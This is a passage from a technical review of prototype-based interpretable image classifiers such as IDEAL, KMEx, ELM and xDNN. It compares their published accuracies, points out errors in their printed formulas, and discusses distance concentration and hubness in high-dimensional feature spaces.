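| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 95.78 | 94.76 | −1.02 |
| EuroSAT | 88.93 | 83.97 | −4.96 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.08 | 93.74 | −2.34 |

Angelov and colleagues describe the real images as lagging "slightly behind", which is fair for CIFAR-10, STL-10 and perhaps pets. But on EuroSAT, using real images raises the error rate from 11.07% to 16.03%, or about 45% more errors. Deep Nearest Centroids lost far less from the same replacement, but its backbone could adapt to the chosen images. Angelov and colleagues can recover part of the loss on CIFAR-10 without training by letting several prototypes vote.

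These results come from the strongest backbone. For weaker ones, the preprint includes a small test on five bird species with 15 prototypes, scored by F1, which combines how many birds of a species the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that species. On ordinary photographs, switching from centres to real images lowered the score from 80.01 to 72.11 with frozen VGG-16 and from 80.10 to 72.64 with ResNet-50, but only from 90.67 to 88.57 with ViT. Using real images therefore seems to lower the score most when the backbone is weak.

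K-means improves on random selection by spreading the prototypes over the class and by averaging images to form each one. Replacing each centre with the nearest real image keeps the spread but removes the averaging, which lets us estimate the two effects separately. With ViT-B on CIFAR-10, random images reach 93.23% accuracy, the real images nearest to the centres 94.04%, and the centres themselves 95.59%. About a third of the gain therefore comes from better coverage and two thirds from averaging. This is only one backbone on one dataset, but it suggests that a better choice of real images can achieve only part of the gain from using the centres.

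The nearest real image is often a poor substitute for the centre because it may be far from it. In the two-number example, it was one unit away. An image that differs from the centre by 1 in each of ViT-B's 768 coordinates is √768, or about 27.7, units away. Every photograph is unusual in some coordinates, so few, if any, are close to the centre in all of them.

Some methods use both the centre and its nearest training image. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) describes KMEx, which follows almost the same procedure as IDEAL. It runs k-means on each class in the feature space of a trained network, then replaces the last layer with a nearest-centre rule. The classifier uses the centres to decide, and users see the training image closest to each centre. This avoids the loss of accuracy, but the displayed image is not the point that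 the classifier used. In the example above, KMEx would correctly label the new image "ship" and show the container ship at (9, 8), which is farther from the new image than the bird is.

Gautam and colleagues defend the substitution by arguing that a k-means centre is unlikely to lie far from the data. They also check whether each prototype is the closest one for at least one training image. Every KMEx prototype passed this check on all seven collections. In their version of ProtoPNet, which compares whole images, between 16% and 70% of the prototypes failed, so a user would have seen examples that never decided how a training image was classified.

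*Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) points out that the weights of an ordinary last layer, if treated as prototypes, may lie far from any image, because training only pushes them to separate the classes. K-means centres are less likely to have this problem.

### The effect of finetuning

When Angelov and colleagues finetuned ViT-B on CIFAR-10, randomly chosen prototypes gave 98.56% accuracy and k-means centres gave 98.53%. The results were similar because finetuning had packed the images of each class close together in the feature space.

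If every image lies within a distance r of its class average, and the averages of any two classes are more than 4r apart, then any selection of prototypes classifies every image correctly, even with one prototype per class. This is because an image is at most 2r from any stored image of its own class and more than 2r from any stored image of another class. If the classifier stores the averages instead, they only need to be more than 2r apart. When the smallest distance between averages is between 2r and 4r, the averages still classify every image correctly, but randomly chosen images may not. In the frozen features of a weaker backbone, this distance is probably often in that range or below it.

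Finetuning doesn't always pack the classes tightly enough for random images to work as well as k-means centres. Angelov and colleagues write that the choice of prototypes makes no significant difference for finetuned models. This fits ViT-B and ResNet-50, but their results for finetuned VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 contradict it. With 1,200 prototypes, random images give 53.83% accuracy and k-means centres give 73.83%. With 10,000 prototypes, the gap is still 9.56 points. The finetuned VGG-16's own accuracy on this task is only 75.08%, so many of its classes must still overlap.

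K-means, by contrast, needs only a handful of prototypes once the backbone has been trained on the task. Gautam and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on each of their seven datasets, then stored five centres per class, or 20 for a two-class face dataset. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original network's in every case. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 85.6% to 85.3% with 50 prototypes in total. They describe the method as needing no retraining, but the backbone had already been trained on the same classes, so these results provide little evidence of how well the method works with a frozen backbone on a new task.

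Finetuning also removes most of the drop in score from using real images instead of k-means centres as prototypes. On the five bird species, finetuned ViT scored 92.85 with the centres and 92.80 with the real images nearest to them.

### The number of prototypes

The preprint varies the number of centres per class for a frozen ResNet-101. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Centres per class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
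|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.34 | 68.17 |
| 25 | 90.32 | 69.63 |
| 100 | 90.58 | 69.97 |
| 250 | 91.28 | 70.34 |
| 500 | 91.70 | 68.85 |
| 1,000 | 91.42 | – |

On CIFAR-10, going from 50 centres in total to 5,000 adds only 2.36 points. Differences of about 0.2 points mean little, because the same setting scores 91.70% here and 91.50% in the preprint's main results. A person can look through the pictures nearest to 50 centres in a few minutes, but gaining those 2.36 points means having 100 times as many centres to check.

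CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so with 500 centres per class every image is its own cluster, and k-means becomes the nearest-neighbour method on the whole training set. Its accuracy, 68.85%, is only 0.68 points higher than with five centres per class, which need a hundredth of the storage. It is also about 1.5 points lower than the best result, which uses 250 centres per class.

That decline fits the explanation that averaging helps by cancelling out the quirks of individual photographs. At 250 centres per class, the average cluster still has two members. At 500, each photograph is its own centre, so even the odd or badly framed ones become prototypes, and new images that resemble them can be given their labels. Storing more examples can therefore make the classifier less accurate as well as harder to inspect.

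### The boundary between classes

K-means clusters each class separately, so the prototypes it produces for one class don't depend on where the other classes are. This can put prototypes in the wrong places even in a trivial case. Suppose each image has a single feature. The ships are at 0, 4 and 8, the birds are at 9, 10 and 11, and each class gets one prototype. K-means puts the prototypes at the class averages, 4 and 10. The border between the classes is then halfway between them, at 7, so the ship at 8 is classified as a bird.

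A method that chose prototypes by counting errors could store the ship at 8 and the bird at 9, since they classify all six images correctly. But these are the most birdlike ship and the most shiplike bird, so anyone who saw only these two would get a strange idea of both classes. Even if the prototypes with the lowest error were easy to compute, they would not necessarily be the ones that best explain a class.

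Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, look for a compromise. They draw a ball of fixed radius ε around each candidate image and say that the candidate covers every training image inside the ball. Good prototypes cover as many images of their own class as possible and as few of other classes, and there should not be many of them. The method tries to minimise the sum

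(images that no prototype of their own class covers) + (times a prototype covers an image of another class) + λ · (number of prototypes)

Here λ is the penalty for each added prototype. It is usually one divided by the number of training images, small enough that it only breaks ties. This problem is also NP-hard, and Bien and Tibshirani prefer to solve it greedily. At each step they add the image with the largest net gain, which is the number of newly covered images of its own class, minus the number of images of other classes in its ball, minus λ. They stop when no image has a positive gain.

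With a radius of 1.5, this procedure would store the bird at 10, which covers all three birds and no ship. It would then add the ships at 0 and 4. Storing the ship at 8 would cover one more ship but also a bird, so the method leaves it out and later misclassifies it. The method takes the other class into account by avoiding the border, even though this causes an error there. Older methods for shrinking a training set, which aim at accuracy, tend to keep the images on the border.

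Bien and Tibshirani tested their method on 7,291 handwritten digits from US postal codes. With 3,372 prototypes it misclassified 2.49% of the test images, against 3.09% when they kept all the training images, a difference of about 12 images out of 2,007. They chose the radius using the test results, which they admit makes the 2.49% too optimistic. Only the first 458 prototypes covered any new training images besides themselves, and the other 2,914 each added only itself.

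Perhaps more usefully, the method determines how many prototypes each class needs. It kept 493 of the 1,194 images of the digit 0 but only seven of the 1,005 images of the digit 1, because people write 1s in much the same way. IDEAL keeps a fixed percentage of each class's images, however varied they are.

The closest comparison with clustering uses k-medoids, a relative of k-means whose centres must be real examples. In a simulation with overlapping classes, running k-medoids on each class separately produced an erratic class boundary, while Bien and Tibshirani's method followed the true boundary fairly well. On six small non-image datasets, using Euclidean distance, their method had a lower error than k-medoids on four, the same error on one and a higher error on one. On a diabetes dataset, their method had 24.2% error with 12 prototypes, while k-medoids had 32.0% error with 194. Some of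 the other differences are only one or two test cases.

Angelov and colleagues cite this work but don't test the method in their feature spaces. It might help most on collections like CIFAR-100 and EuroSAT, where using real images as prototypes lowers accuracy by several points. It is unlikely to make up the whole loss, since it doesn't average examples either. When Bien and Tibshirani used Euclidean distance on the digits, they added 100 k-means centres to the candidates, because using only real examples is a disadvantage in a space with many dimensions.

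### Typical and atypical examples

K-means and Bien and Tibshirani's method both favour typical images, which can make a class look simpler to a user than it is. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) therefore select two sets of examples in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*. The prototypes show what most of the data look like, and the "criticisms" are real examples that the prototypes represent badly.

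Their method, MMD-critic, is named after maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections of points differ. It first adds prototypes one by one so that the set resembles the whole collection as closely as possible. It then picks criticisms from places where the data are much denser or sparser than the prototypes, with an extra term that keeps the criticisms different from one another. Kim and colleagues applied it to the postal digits and to ImageNet pictures, for which they used features from an already trained network.

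When Kim and colleagues tested MMD-critic as a nearest-neighbour classifier, they used only the prototypes, not the criticisms. The criticisms are meant for people, but there is little evidence that they help. In a pilot study, three participants each answered 21 questions, assigning a new image to one of two groups after seeing all the images, the prototypes, the prototypes with criticisms, or a random sample. One participant reported less confusion and more clues about which features mattered when shown prototypes with criticisms, but three people are far too few to establish an effect.

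*Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) describes a later method that also gives each selected example an importance weight. The number of images in each k-means cluster is a rough equivalent that is easy to compute. IDEAL's winner-takes-all rule does not use this number, so a centre that represents three odd photographs counts as much as one that represents several hundred ordinary ones.

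## Choosing prototypes in one pass over the data: ELM and xDNN

K-means goes through the training images many times, so it can't start until all of them are available. If a hundred new pictures of ships arrive the next day, it is usually rerun on everything. ELM (Evolving Local Means) and xDNN process each image once, update a small set of stored values and then discard the image's features. This suits data that arrive in a stream, such as frames from a camera on a vehicle. Both methods need a frozen backbone because they couldn't recompute their prototypes after finetuning.

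### Mean-shift and ELM

Dutta Baruah and Angelov, in *Evolving Local Means Method for Clustering of Streaming Data* (2012), designed ELM as a one-pass version of mean-shift, a clustering method that searches for the places where the data are densest. Mean-shift draws a ball of radius r around a point, averages the data inside it, moves the point to that average and repeats until the point stops moving. Points that end up in the same place form a cluster.

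This works because the average of a point's neighbours lies in the direction in which the data become denser. Let M(x) be the average of the data in the ball around x, minus x itself. With a suitable estimate p(x) of the density and n coordinates per point, the slope of the density is

∇p(x) = p(x) · (n + 2)/r² · M(x)

A step of r²/(n + 2) times ∇p(x)/p(x) therefore equals M(x) and moves the point to the average of its neighbours. The steps are long where the data are sparse and shorter near a peak.

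Mean-shift, however, has to keep all the data and compare the points with one another repeatedly. When Dutta Baruah and Angelov ran their mean-shift program on 3,000 artificial points, it took 18.4 seconds, and another 18.4 seconds after they added one point. ELM took 0.93 seconds for the 3,000 points and 0.02 seconds for the extra one.

ELM saves this time by skipping the journey. In a region with only one peak, mean-shift would eventually bring every point to the region's average, so ELM assigns the point to that average straight away. For each cluster it keeps the centre μ, a spread σ, the number of members and two running sums from which it can update the others. The user chooses the radius r. When a new point arrives, ELM does the following:

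1. It measures the distance from the point to every centre.
2. It finds the clusters for which this distance is less than max(σ, r) + r, and adds the point to the closest of them.
3. If there is no such cluster, the point becomes the centre of a new one.
4. If a cluster has gained a point, ELM checks whether its centre is now closer to another centre than max(σ₁, r) + max(σ₂, r), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two spreads. If so, it merges the two clusters.

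One can picture a ball around each centre, whose radius is the larger of σ and r, and a ball of radius r around the new point. The point joins a cluster if their balls overlap, and two clusters merge if their balls overlap.

### How the order of arrival changes the result

Suppose each image has a single feature, r is 1, and three ships have the values 0, 1.8 and 3.6. If they arrive in that order, the ship at 0 starts a cluster. The ship at 1.8 is less than 1 + 1 = 2 from the cluster's centre, so it joins, and the centre moves to 0.9. The ship at 3.6 is 2.7 from that centre, so it starts its own cluster. The two centres don't merge, because they are 2.7 apart and the limit is 2. The prototypes are 0.9 and 3.6.

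If the ships arrive in the opposite order, the ones at 3.6 and 1.8 form a cluster and the one at 0 stays alone, so the prototypes are 2.7 and 0. Mean-shift moves all the points by the same rule, whatever their order. With a ball of radius 2, its first step moves the outer ships to 0.9 and 2.7 and leaves the middle one at 1.8.

The difference can change the label of a new image, even though the classifier has learned from the same three ships in both cases. Suppose the classifier also has a bird prototype at 6, and a new ship arrives at 4.5, which is 1.5 away from the bird prototype. If the ship prototypes are at 0.9 and 3.6, the nearest one is 0.9 away, so the label is "ship". If they are at 0 and 2.7, the nearest one is 1.8 away, so the label is "bird".

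Dutta Baruah and Angelov knew that the order of the data affects ELM's results, and averaged them over ten random orders of each dataset. In *ELM Decision Branching* (2021), a master's thesis at Delft, Moree studied the problem more closely with a new implementation. In one example, ELM correctly divided 20 points into two groups. When Moree reordered the same points, ELM merged the groups after the fifth point and returned a single cluster. ELM can't undo a merge, even if later points clearly form two groups.

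Moree then generated 1,000 datasets with three groups each. ELM put everything into one cluster in 68 of them, and mean-shift did so in 10. When the groups were at least r apart, as ELM's theory requires, ELM made this mistake in five datasets and mean-shift in none. Groups of photographs of similar animals are unlikely to be that far apart in a frozen feature space.

ELM was also more sensitive to the radius than mean-shift. On 50 artificial datasets, mean-shift gave consistently good clusters for any radius between 2 and 4.5, while ELM needed a radius very close to 2.

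Some of the unwanted mergers may come from an inconsistency in the original paper. Its text defines σ as an average distance from the centre, but the algorithm in its appendix computes a variance, which is an average squared distance. This makes no difference for the three ships, because both values are below r, but it matters in Moree's example, where r is 1.7. One cluster's σ had reached 3.6 after four points, so the limit for a merger was 3.6 + 1.7 = 5.3, and the cluster merged with a neighbour 4.7 away. Judging by the coordinates Moree lists, the four points averaged at most about 2.2 from their centre. With that value the limit would have been 3.9, and the clusters would have stayed separate at that step.

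### How xDNN picks prototypes

xDNN replaces the radius with a rule about density. Angelov and Soares first standardise each of the 4,096 features, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and then rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The rescaling cancels the standardising, so the result would be the same without it. More importantly, rescaling requires the smallest and largest value of each feature over all the images. The selection that follows takes one pass, but on a real stream these values would have to come from somewhere else, such as an earlier sample.

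The method then treats each class separately. After i images of a class, it has the running mean μ of their feature vectors and the running mean Σ of their squared lengths. When image i arrives, xDNN updates both:

μᵢ = ((i − 1)/i) · μᵢ₋₁ + (1/i) · xᵢ

Σᵢ = ((i − 1)/i) · Σᵢ₋₁ + (1/i) · |xᵢ|²

The density at any point x is then

D(x) = 1 / (1 + |x − μᵢ|² + Σᵢ − |μᵢ|²)

The method computes the density of the new image and of every existing prototype of the class. If the new image's density is at least as high as the highest prototype density, or at least as low as the lowest, the image becomes a prototype. Otherwise it joins the closest prototype, and that prototype's vector moves.

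The formula is simpler than it looks. The part Σᵢ − |μᵢ|² is the variance of the class so far and is the same for every x, so only the distance to the class mean makes one density higher than another. An image therefore becomes a prototype if it is closer to the class mean than every existing prototype, or farther from it than every existing prototype. With a single feature, the first four images of a class might be handled like this:

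| New image | Class mean | Distance of the new image from the mean | Distances of the prototypes from the mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | – | Prototype |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Prototype |
| 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.23 and 0.03 | Prototype |
| 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.19, 0.01 and 0.31 | Joins the prototype at 0.40 |

The second image of a class always becomes a prototype, because with only one prototype the highest and lowest densities are equal. After that, the rule selects the most central and the most extreme images seen so far.

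This density has only one peak, at the class mean, so the printed rule doesn't find the local peaks that Angelov and Soares describe as prototypes. If half the ships are near 0 and the other half near 10, the density is highest at 5, where there are no ships. The rule can also miss a new kind of image. Suppose the class mean is at 10 and the prototypes are at 11 and 18. A ship of a new kind arrives at 4 and leaves the mean almost unchanged. It is 7 from the closest prototype, but it doesn't become a prototype because its distance from the mean is 6, which is between the existing prototypes' distances of 1 and 8. ELM with a small radius would have started a new cluster for it.

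### Two problems with the printed update

When an image x joins a prototype p that already has S members, a running mean would weight p by S/(S + 1) and x by 1/(S + 1). In the formula that Angelov and Soares print, both weights are S/(S + 1).

This makes no difference for the second member, since both weights are one half. In the example, the image at 0.45 moves the prototype from 0.40 to 0.425. If an image at 0.43 joins next, the running mean is 0.427, but the printed formula gives ⅔ · 0.425 + ⅔ · 0.43 = 0.57, far above both values. With many members, each addition would nearly double the prototype vector. The printed formula is almost certainly a misprint, because the formula for the class mean in the same paper has the correct weights, and a classifier that followed the printed version could hardly work as well as xDNN does.

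The other problem affects the explanation. When xDNN creates a prototype, it stores an image and its feature vector. Later updates change the vector, the number of members and a radius, but not the image. After 400 ships have joined a prototype, its vector is the average of about 400 ships, while its image is still the first ship in the group. Yet Angelov and Soares emphasise that their prototypes are actual training images, not averages.

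If the program follows the corrected formula, xDNN classifies with averages and shows real images, much like KMEx. But KMEx shows the training image closest to the centre, while xDNN shows an image that may have become a prototype because it was unusual.

The accuracy results fit this reading. On CIFAR-10 with a frozen ResNet-50, Angelov and colleagues report 81.44% accuracy for xDNN with 115 prototypes, about 16 points more than for 120 random images. If the classifier used the selected images' own features, a set of the most central and most extreme images would probably not beat random images by so much. The gap is easier to explain if most of the stored vectors are averages.

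### The claim that xDNN has no parameters

According to Angelov and Soares, xDNN derives its model from the data with "no user- or problem-specific thresholds, parameters or intervention". The IDEAL preprint also calls it parameter-free. This is true in one practical sense, because xDNN doesn't require the user to choose the number of prototypes, as k-means does, or a radius, as ELM does.

xDNN does contain a radius, which starts at √(2 − 2cos 30°), or about 0.52. This is the distance between two vectors of length 1 that point in directions 30 degrees apart. Angelov and Soares consider two such vectors similar if the angle between them is smaller than that, and they call the radius "data derived". It is the same for every dataset, so it is really a constant that they chose in advance.

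The choice matters less than one might expect, because the printed algorithm updates the radius but never uses it to select a prototype or label an image. The update formula is also a problem, because it subtracts the squared length of the prototype's vector from 1, which makes sense only if vectors have a length of at most 1. A vector of 4,096 features all equal to 0.1 has a squared length of about 41, which would make the squared radius negative.

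A more serious doubt is whether the number of prototypes reflects anything about the images. STL-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 500 training images per class, and STL-10 is much easier, but with frozen ViT-B features xDNN chose 8.4 prototypes per class for STL-10 and 8.3 for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, it chose between 10.3 and 11.8 per class with all four backbones that Angelov and colleagues tried. The number stayed between 10.2 and 11.7 even after finetuning, which rearranges the whole feature space.

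This follows from the selection rule. Suppose the images arrive in random order and the class mean stays fixed. The tenth image then has a one in ten chance of being the farthest from the mean so far, and the same chance of being the closest. In general, the kth image has a 2/k chance of becoming a prototype. Adding these chances gives about 13 prototypes for 500 images and 17 for 5,000, whatever the images show. The actual numbers are about a third lower, perhaps because the mean and the prototypes move, but they grow at nearly the same rate.

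So the number of prototypes depends mainly on how many images a class has. A class with many distinct varieties gets hardly more prototypes than a uniform class of the same size. Bien and Tibshirani's method does respond to variety, but it requires a radius parameter. xDNN has no parameter that a user can change to get more detail or fewer prototypes.

The order of the images also affects the result. Over five runs on EuroSAT, xDNN's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.05 points, compared with 0.54 for random selection and 0.16 for k-means. On Caltech-101, the standard deviations were 0.94, 0.32 and 0.44 respectively. The published procedure has no random step, so the variation probably comes from the order of the images.

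### The four methods on the same features

The table shows percentage accuracy on frozen ViT-B features, with the number of prototypes in brackets. The ELM results and the prototype counts come from the preprint, and the other accuracies come from the journal version.

| Images | ELM | Random images | xDNN | K-means centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.61 (6,685) | 93.23 (5,000) | 93.59 (112) | 95.59 (5,000) |
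| CIFAR-100 | 69.94 (8,828) | 72.39 (10,000) | 76.24 (830) | 79.12 (10,000) |
| STL-10 | 95.27 (271) | 98.55 (500) | 98.63 (84) | 99.32 (500) |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 90.85 (122) | 90.83 (365) | 94.3 (239) | 94.07 (365) |
| EuroSAT | 83.69 (528) | 82.76 (2,154) | 85.24 (102) | 91.43 (2,154) |
| Caltech-101 | 91.12 (516) | 89.42 (649) | 94.61 (579) | 94.46 (649) |

The preprint contains two results for xDNN on pets, 94.3% in a chart and 96.30% in a table. Angelov and colleagues give 94.3% in the journal version, but Zhang (2025), one of IDEAL's developers, still gives both in the doctoral thesis *Interpretable Deep Learning and its application to Earth Observation*. The lower figure is more plausible because 96.30% would put xDNN almost two points above the linear probe, a lead it doesn't come close to on any other collection, and even above k-means on the larger ViT-L. With the lower figure,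 xDNN and k-means are practically level on pets, as they are on Caltech-101.

#### ELM's poor results

ELM does worse than random selection on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, even though it uses a third more prototypes on CIFAR-10. This is surprising for a method that averages its examples. The cause is probably that ELM distributes prototypes by distance alone. An odd photograph that is far from everything else gets its own cluster, while hundreds of ordinary photographs may share one centre that counts no more than the odd one. Random selection takes more examples from regions with more images, so most of its prototypes are ordinary.

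With weaker backbones, ELM does better than random selection. Using frozen VGG-16 features on CIFAR-10, it reaches 72.31% accuracy with 1,762 prototypes, compared with 65.06% for 5,000 random images. On CIFAR-100, it reaches 48.53% with 2,878 prototypes, compared with 37.74% for 10,000 random images. ELM also scores higher with both ResNets, by 0.56 to 3.57 points. Averaging helps most when individual images have unreliable features, and with these backbones the benefit apparently outweighs the harm done by odd images.

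These results may not show ELM at its best. Angelov and colleagues tried several radii and kept one that produced no more prototypes than 20% of the number of training images. On CIFAR-10 they used a radius of 8 for ResNet-50, 10 for ResNet-101, 12 for ViT-B and 19 for VGG-16. On CIFAR-100 they used the same radii except for ResNet-101, where they used 11, and on the other four collections they used 13. The 20% limit still allowed a wide range, and with ViT-B, ELM's prototypes made up between 2.4% and 17.7% of the training images. Since Moree found that ELM needs a precise radius, choosing the radius that gives the highest accuracy might change ELM's place in the ranking.

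Although ELM depends on the order of the images, its accuracy varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.14 points. This is weak evidence that order doesn't matter in large feature spaces, because Angelov and colleagues don't report whether they shuffled the images between runs.

#### xDNN and k-means with similar numbers of prototypes

xDNN's result on CIFAR-10 looks impressive, since it slightly outperforms 5,000 random images with 112 prototypes. But the table compares it with k-means at 5,000 prototypes, and Angelov and colleagues ran no small k-means classifier on ViT-B. They did so for the other backbones on CIFAR-10:

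| Backbone | Random images (120) | xDNN (103 to 118) | K-means centres (120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 50.13 | 70.03 | 74.48 |
| ResNet-50 | 65.55 | 81.44 | 84.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 78.08 | 88.13 | 90.19 |

K-means is 2.06 to 4.45 points more accurate than xDNN here with nearly the same number of prototypes. It is also more accurate with far fewer. With ResNet-101, five centres per class (50 on CIFAR-10 and 500 on CIFAR-100) beat xDNN's 118 prototypes on CIFAR-10 by 1.21 points and its 878 on CIFAR-100 by 3.57. xDNN therefore seems able to use few prototypes mostly because these feature spaces need few, provided the prototypes are averages.

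xDNN's advantage is speed. On the frozen ViT-B features for CIFAR-10, it took nine seconds longer than random selection, while k-means with 5,000 centres took 328 seconds longer. ELM took 292 seconds longer, so its single pass saved only 36 seconds compared with k-means. ELM is slow with thousands of clusters because it has to compare each image with every centre of its class. With 120 centres on ResNet-50, k-means took 116 seconds longer than random selection, and xDNN took 18 seconds longer.

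Whether such savings matter depends on the data. None of these six collections is a stream, and the ViT-B features of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take up about 154 megabytes, so an ordinary laptop can store them and run k-means on them. Even when classes arrive a few at a time, Angelov and colleagues run k-means once on each new class.

For very large collections, mini-batch k-means is a compromise between k-means and a single pass. It updates the centres from a small portion of the data at each step. Zhang uses it to map floods, where every pixel of a satellite image is a separate example, and stores 500 prototypes each for land, water and cloud.

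## From distances to a class label

These methods label a new image by measuring its distance to each prototype and converting those distances into a single class.

### Distances and scores

IDEAL uses the Euclidean distance, d. This distance is 0 for identical points and has no upper limit, so a value such as 28 is hard to interpret on its own. Angelov and colleagues mention two ways to turn distances into numbers between 0 and 1. One is the exponential e^(−d), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The other is to divide each distance by the sum of the distances to all prototypes.

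xDNN uses a different formula, the Cauchy similarity, which Angelov and Soares write as

S = 1 / (1 + d²/σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the data. The table applies all three formulas to the two-number example, in which a new image lies at (2, 4), with σ² set to 4.

| Prototype | Distance | Exponential | Share of the summed distances | Cauchy similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ship | 1.41 | 0.243 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
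| Second ship | 2.00 | 0.135 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Bird | 4.47 | 0.011 | 0.57 | 0.17 |

A high exponential or Cauchy score means the prototype is close, while a high share means it is far away. All three put the prototypes in the same order, so the choice of formula affects how convincing the result looks but not the label. The first ship scores 1.8 times as high as the second with the exponential, but only 1.33 times as high with the Cauchy formula. If the backbone's numbers were all ten times larger, the first ship's exponential score would be about 350 times the second's, even though the pictures and their order would be the same. None of these scores is a probability that the label is right.

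### The nearest prototype

Winner-takes-all assigns an image the class of its nearest prototype. xDNN finds the most similar prototype within each class and then chooses the most similar of these, which gives the same label as comparing all the prototypes at once.

IDEAL's printed formulas contain an error. Angelov and colleagues define d as the negative of the Euclidean distance, so a larger value means a closer prototype, but they then pick the prototype with the smallest d. In the example, the three values are −1.41, −2.00 and −4.47. The smallest is −4.47, so the formulas, taken literally, would label the image "bird", the class of the farthest prototype. Their program could not have reached the reported accuracies this way. The journal version repeats the error, although picking the smallest value is correct there for xDNN, which uses the negative of the Cauchy similarity.

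### A ship among 5,000 prototypes

Angelov and colleagues illustrate the method with a picture of a ship from CIFAR-10, using frozen ViT-B features and 500 real images per class as prototypes. The three nearest prototypes are ships, at distances of 28.145, 28.272 and 28.735. The farthest are a bird, a deer and a horse, all at about 52.96. Winner-takes-all uses only the nearest prototype, so it labels the picture "ship".

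They also report each distance divided by the sum of all 5,000, which is 0.000119 for the nearest ship and about 0.000223 for the farthest prototypes. The 5,000 shares add up to 1, so the average share is 0.0002 and the nearest ship is at about 59% of the average distance. Working backwards, the average distance is about 47.4.

A reader therefore needs to know the number of prototypes to tell from the score how the nearest prototype compares with a typical one. With 50 prototypes and the same average distance, the same ship would score 0.0119, a hundred times higher, even though it would be no closer to its nearest prototype.

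The score also doesn't show how close the decision was, which depends on the distance to the nearest prototype that is not a ship. Angelov and colleagues show only the three nearest prototypes, all ships, and the three farthest. The third ship is 28.735 away, so no prototype of another class is closer than that, but an aeroplane could be at 28.8. The distance to the horse, 52.96, doesn't rule this out.

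### Voting among several prototypes

Angelov and colleagues also let the k nearest prototypes vote on CIFAR-10 with ViT-B, using the real images nearest to the cluster centres:

| Number of votes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94.04 |
| 3 | 94.91 |
| 5 | 95.22 |
| 7 | 95.32 |
| 9 | 95.34 |
| 15 | 95.30 |

The cluster centres reached 95.59% with winner-takes-all. Nine votes therefore recover 1.30 of the 1.55 points lost by replacing the centres with real images, and three votes recover more than half. Results with seven to fifteen votes differ by at most four of the 10,000 test images. Voting probably helps for the same reason averaging does.

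But voting makes the explanation more complicated. With one vote, a user sees only the picture that determines the label. With nine, the explanation is nine pictures and a count, and the nearest picture may not belong to the winning class. Three votes seem a reasonable compromise, since a user can still take in three pictures at a glance.

Voting also needs enough prototypes per class. If each class has only five, at least four of the nine votes must come from other classes, however clear the picture is.

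### Why distances bunch together

The nearest prototype is good evidence for a label only if it is noticeably nearer than the others. This becomes less likely as the number of coordinates grows. A squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate. If the terms are independent, using 100 times as many coordinates makes the typical sum 100 times larger but its random variation only 10 times larger. The distances therefore differ less relative to their size, an effect called distance concentration.

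*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates how similar the distances between points with many coordinates can be. In a sample of 10,000 distances between random points with 300 coordinates, most are around 25 and none is below 20. Every point still has a nearest neighbour, but a little noise is likely to change which one it is.

Distances between image features vary more than distances between random points, because the features' coordinates partly repeat one another. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) estimates the intrinsic dimension of 50 datasets. A dataset's intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of coordinates needed to preserve its distances. For one dataset with 216 features, the estimate is about 8.5. Images also form groups, so some prototypes are much closer than others. In the ship example, the farthest prototype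 is almost twice as far away as the nearest.

A bird example from Angelov and colleagues' experiment with marked pictures is much less clear. A frozen ViT-B classifier correctly labels a picture of a black-footed albatross. The nearest prototype is a black-footed albatross at a distance of 39.120, followed by a sooty albatross at 39.138 and another black-footed albatross at 39.164. The farthest prototype shown, a groove-billed ani, is at 39.925, only 2% farther than the nearest.

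The distances to the two albatross species differ by 0.018, or about 0.05%. A slightly different crop of the photograph could probably reverse their order and change the label. A vote among the three nearest examples would also give the right answer, by two to one. But a user who sees only the nearest example can't tell that the decision was nearly a tie.

### Hubs

Having many coordinates can also make a few points appear among the nearest neighbours of many others. Radovanović and colleagues call these points hubs. For each point, they count how many other points have it among their k nearest neighbours. The average count is always k, because every point has k neighbours, but the counts can be very unequal. With 10,000 random points and k = 5, the skewness of the counts rose from 0.12 with three coordinates to 2.06 with 20 and 19.21 with 100. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of zero.

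Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, give a simple explanation for random points centred on the origin. With many coordinates, any two such points lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so by Pythagoras' theorem

|x − y|² ≈ |x|² + |y|²

When we look for the point y nearest to a given x, the term |x|² is the same for every candidate. The nearest point is therefore likely to have a small |y|² and lie close to the centre of the data. This is true for almost every x, so we keep choosing the same few central points.

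Salvy and colleagues also measured hubness in real feature spaces with k = 5. The table shows how often the most popular 1% of images appear as neighbours, as a ratio to the average image, and what share of images never appear. Without hubness, the ratio would be slightly above 2 and the share below 1%.

| Images | Backbone | Most popular 1%, relative to the average | Images that are never neighbours |
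|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 10.4 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | DINOv2 | 6.5 | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | DINOv3 | 9.0 | 24% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 12.6 | 20% |
| ImageNet | DINOv2 | 4.4 | 10% |
| ImageNet | DINOv3 | 8.0 | 20% |

Hubness evidently persists in newer backbones. DINOv2 has the least hubness here and the fewest coordinates, 1,024 against 4,096 for the other two. But having many coordinates is not enough to produce hubs. Points spread evenly over a sphere have none, even in high dimensions, because no point is more central than any other.

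#### Hubs as prototypes

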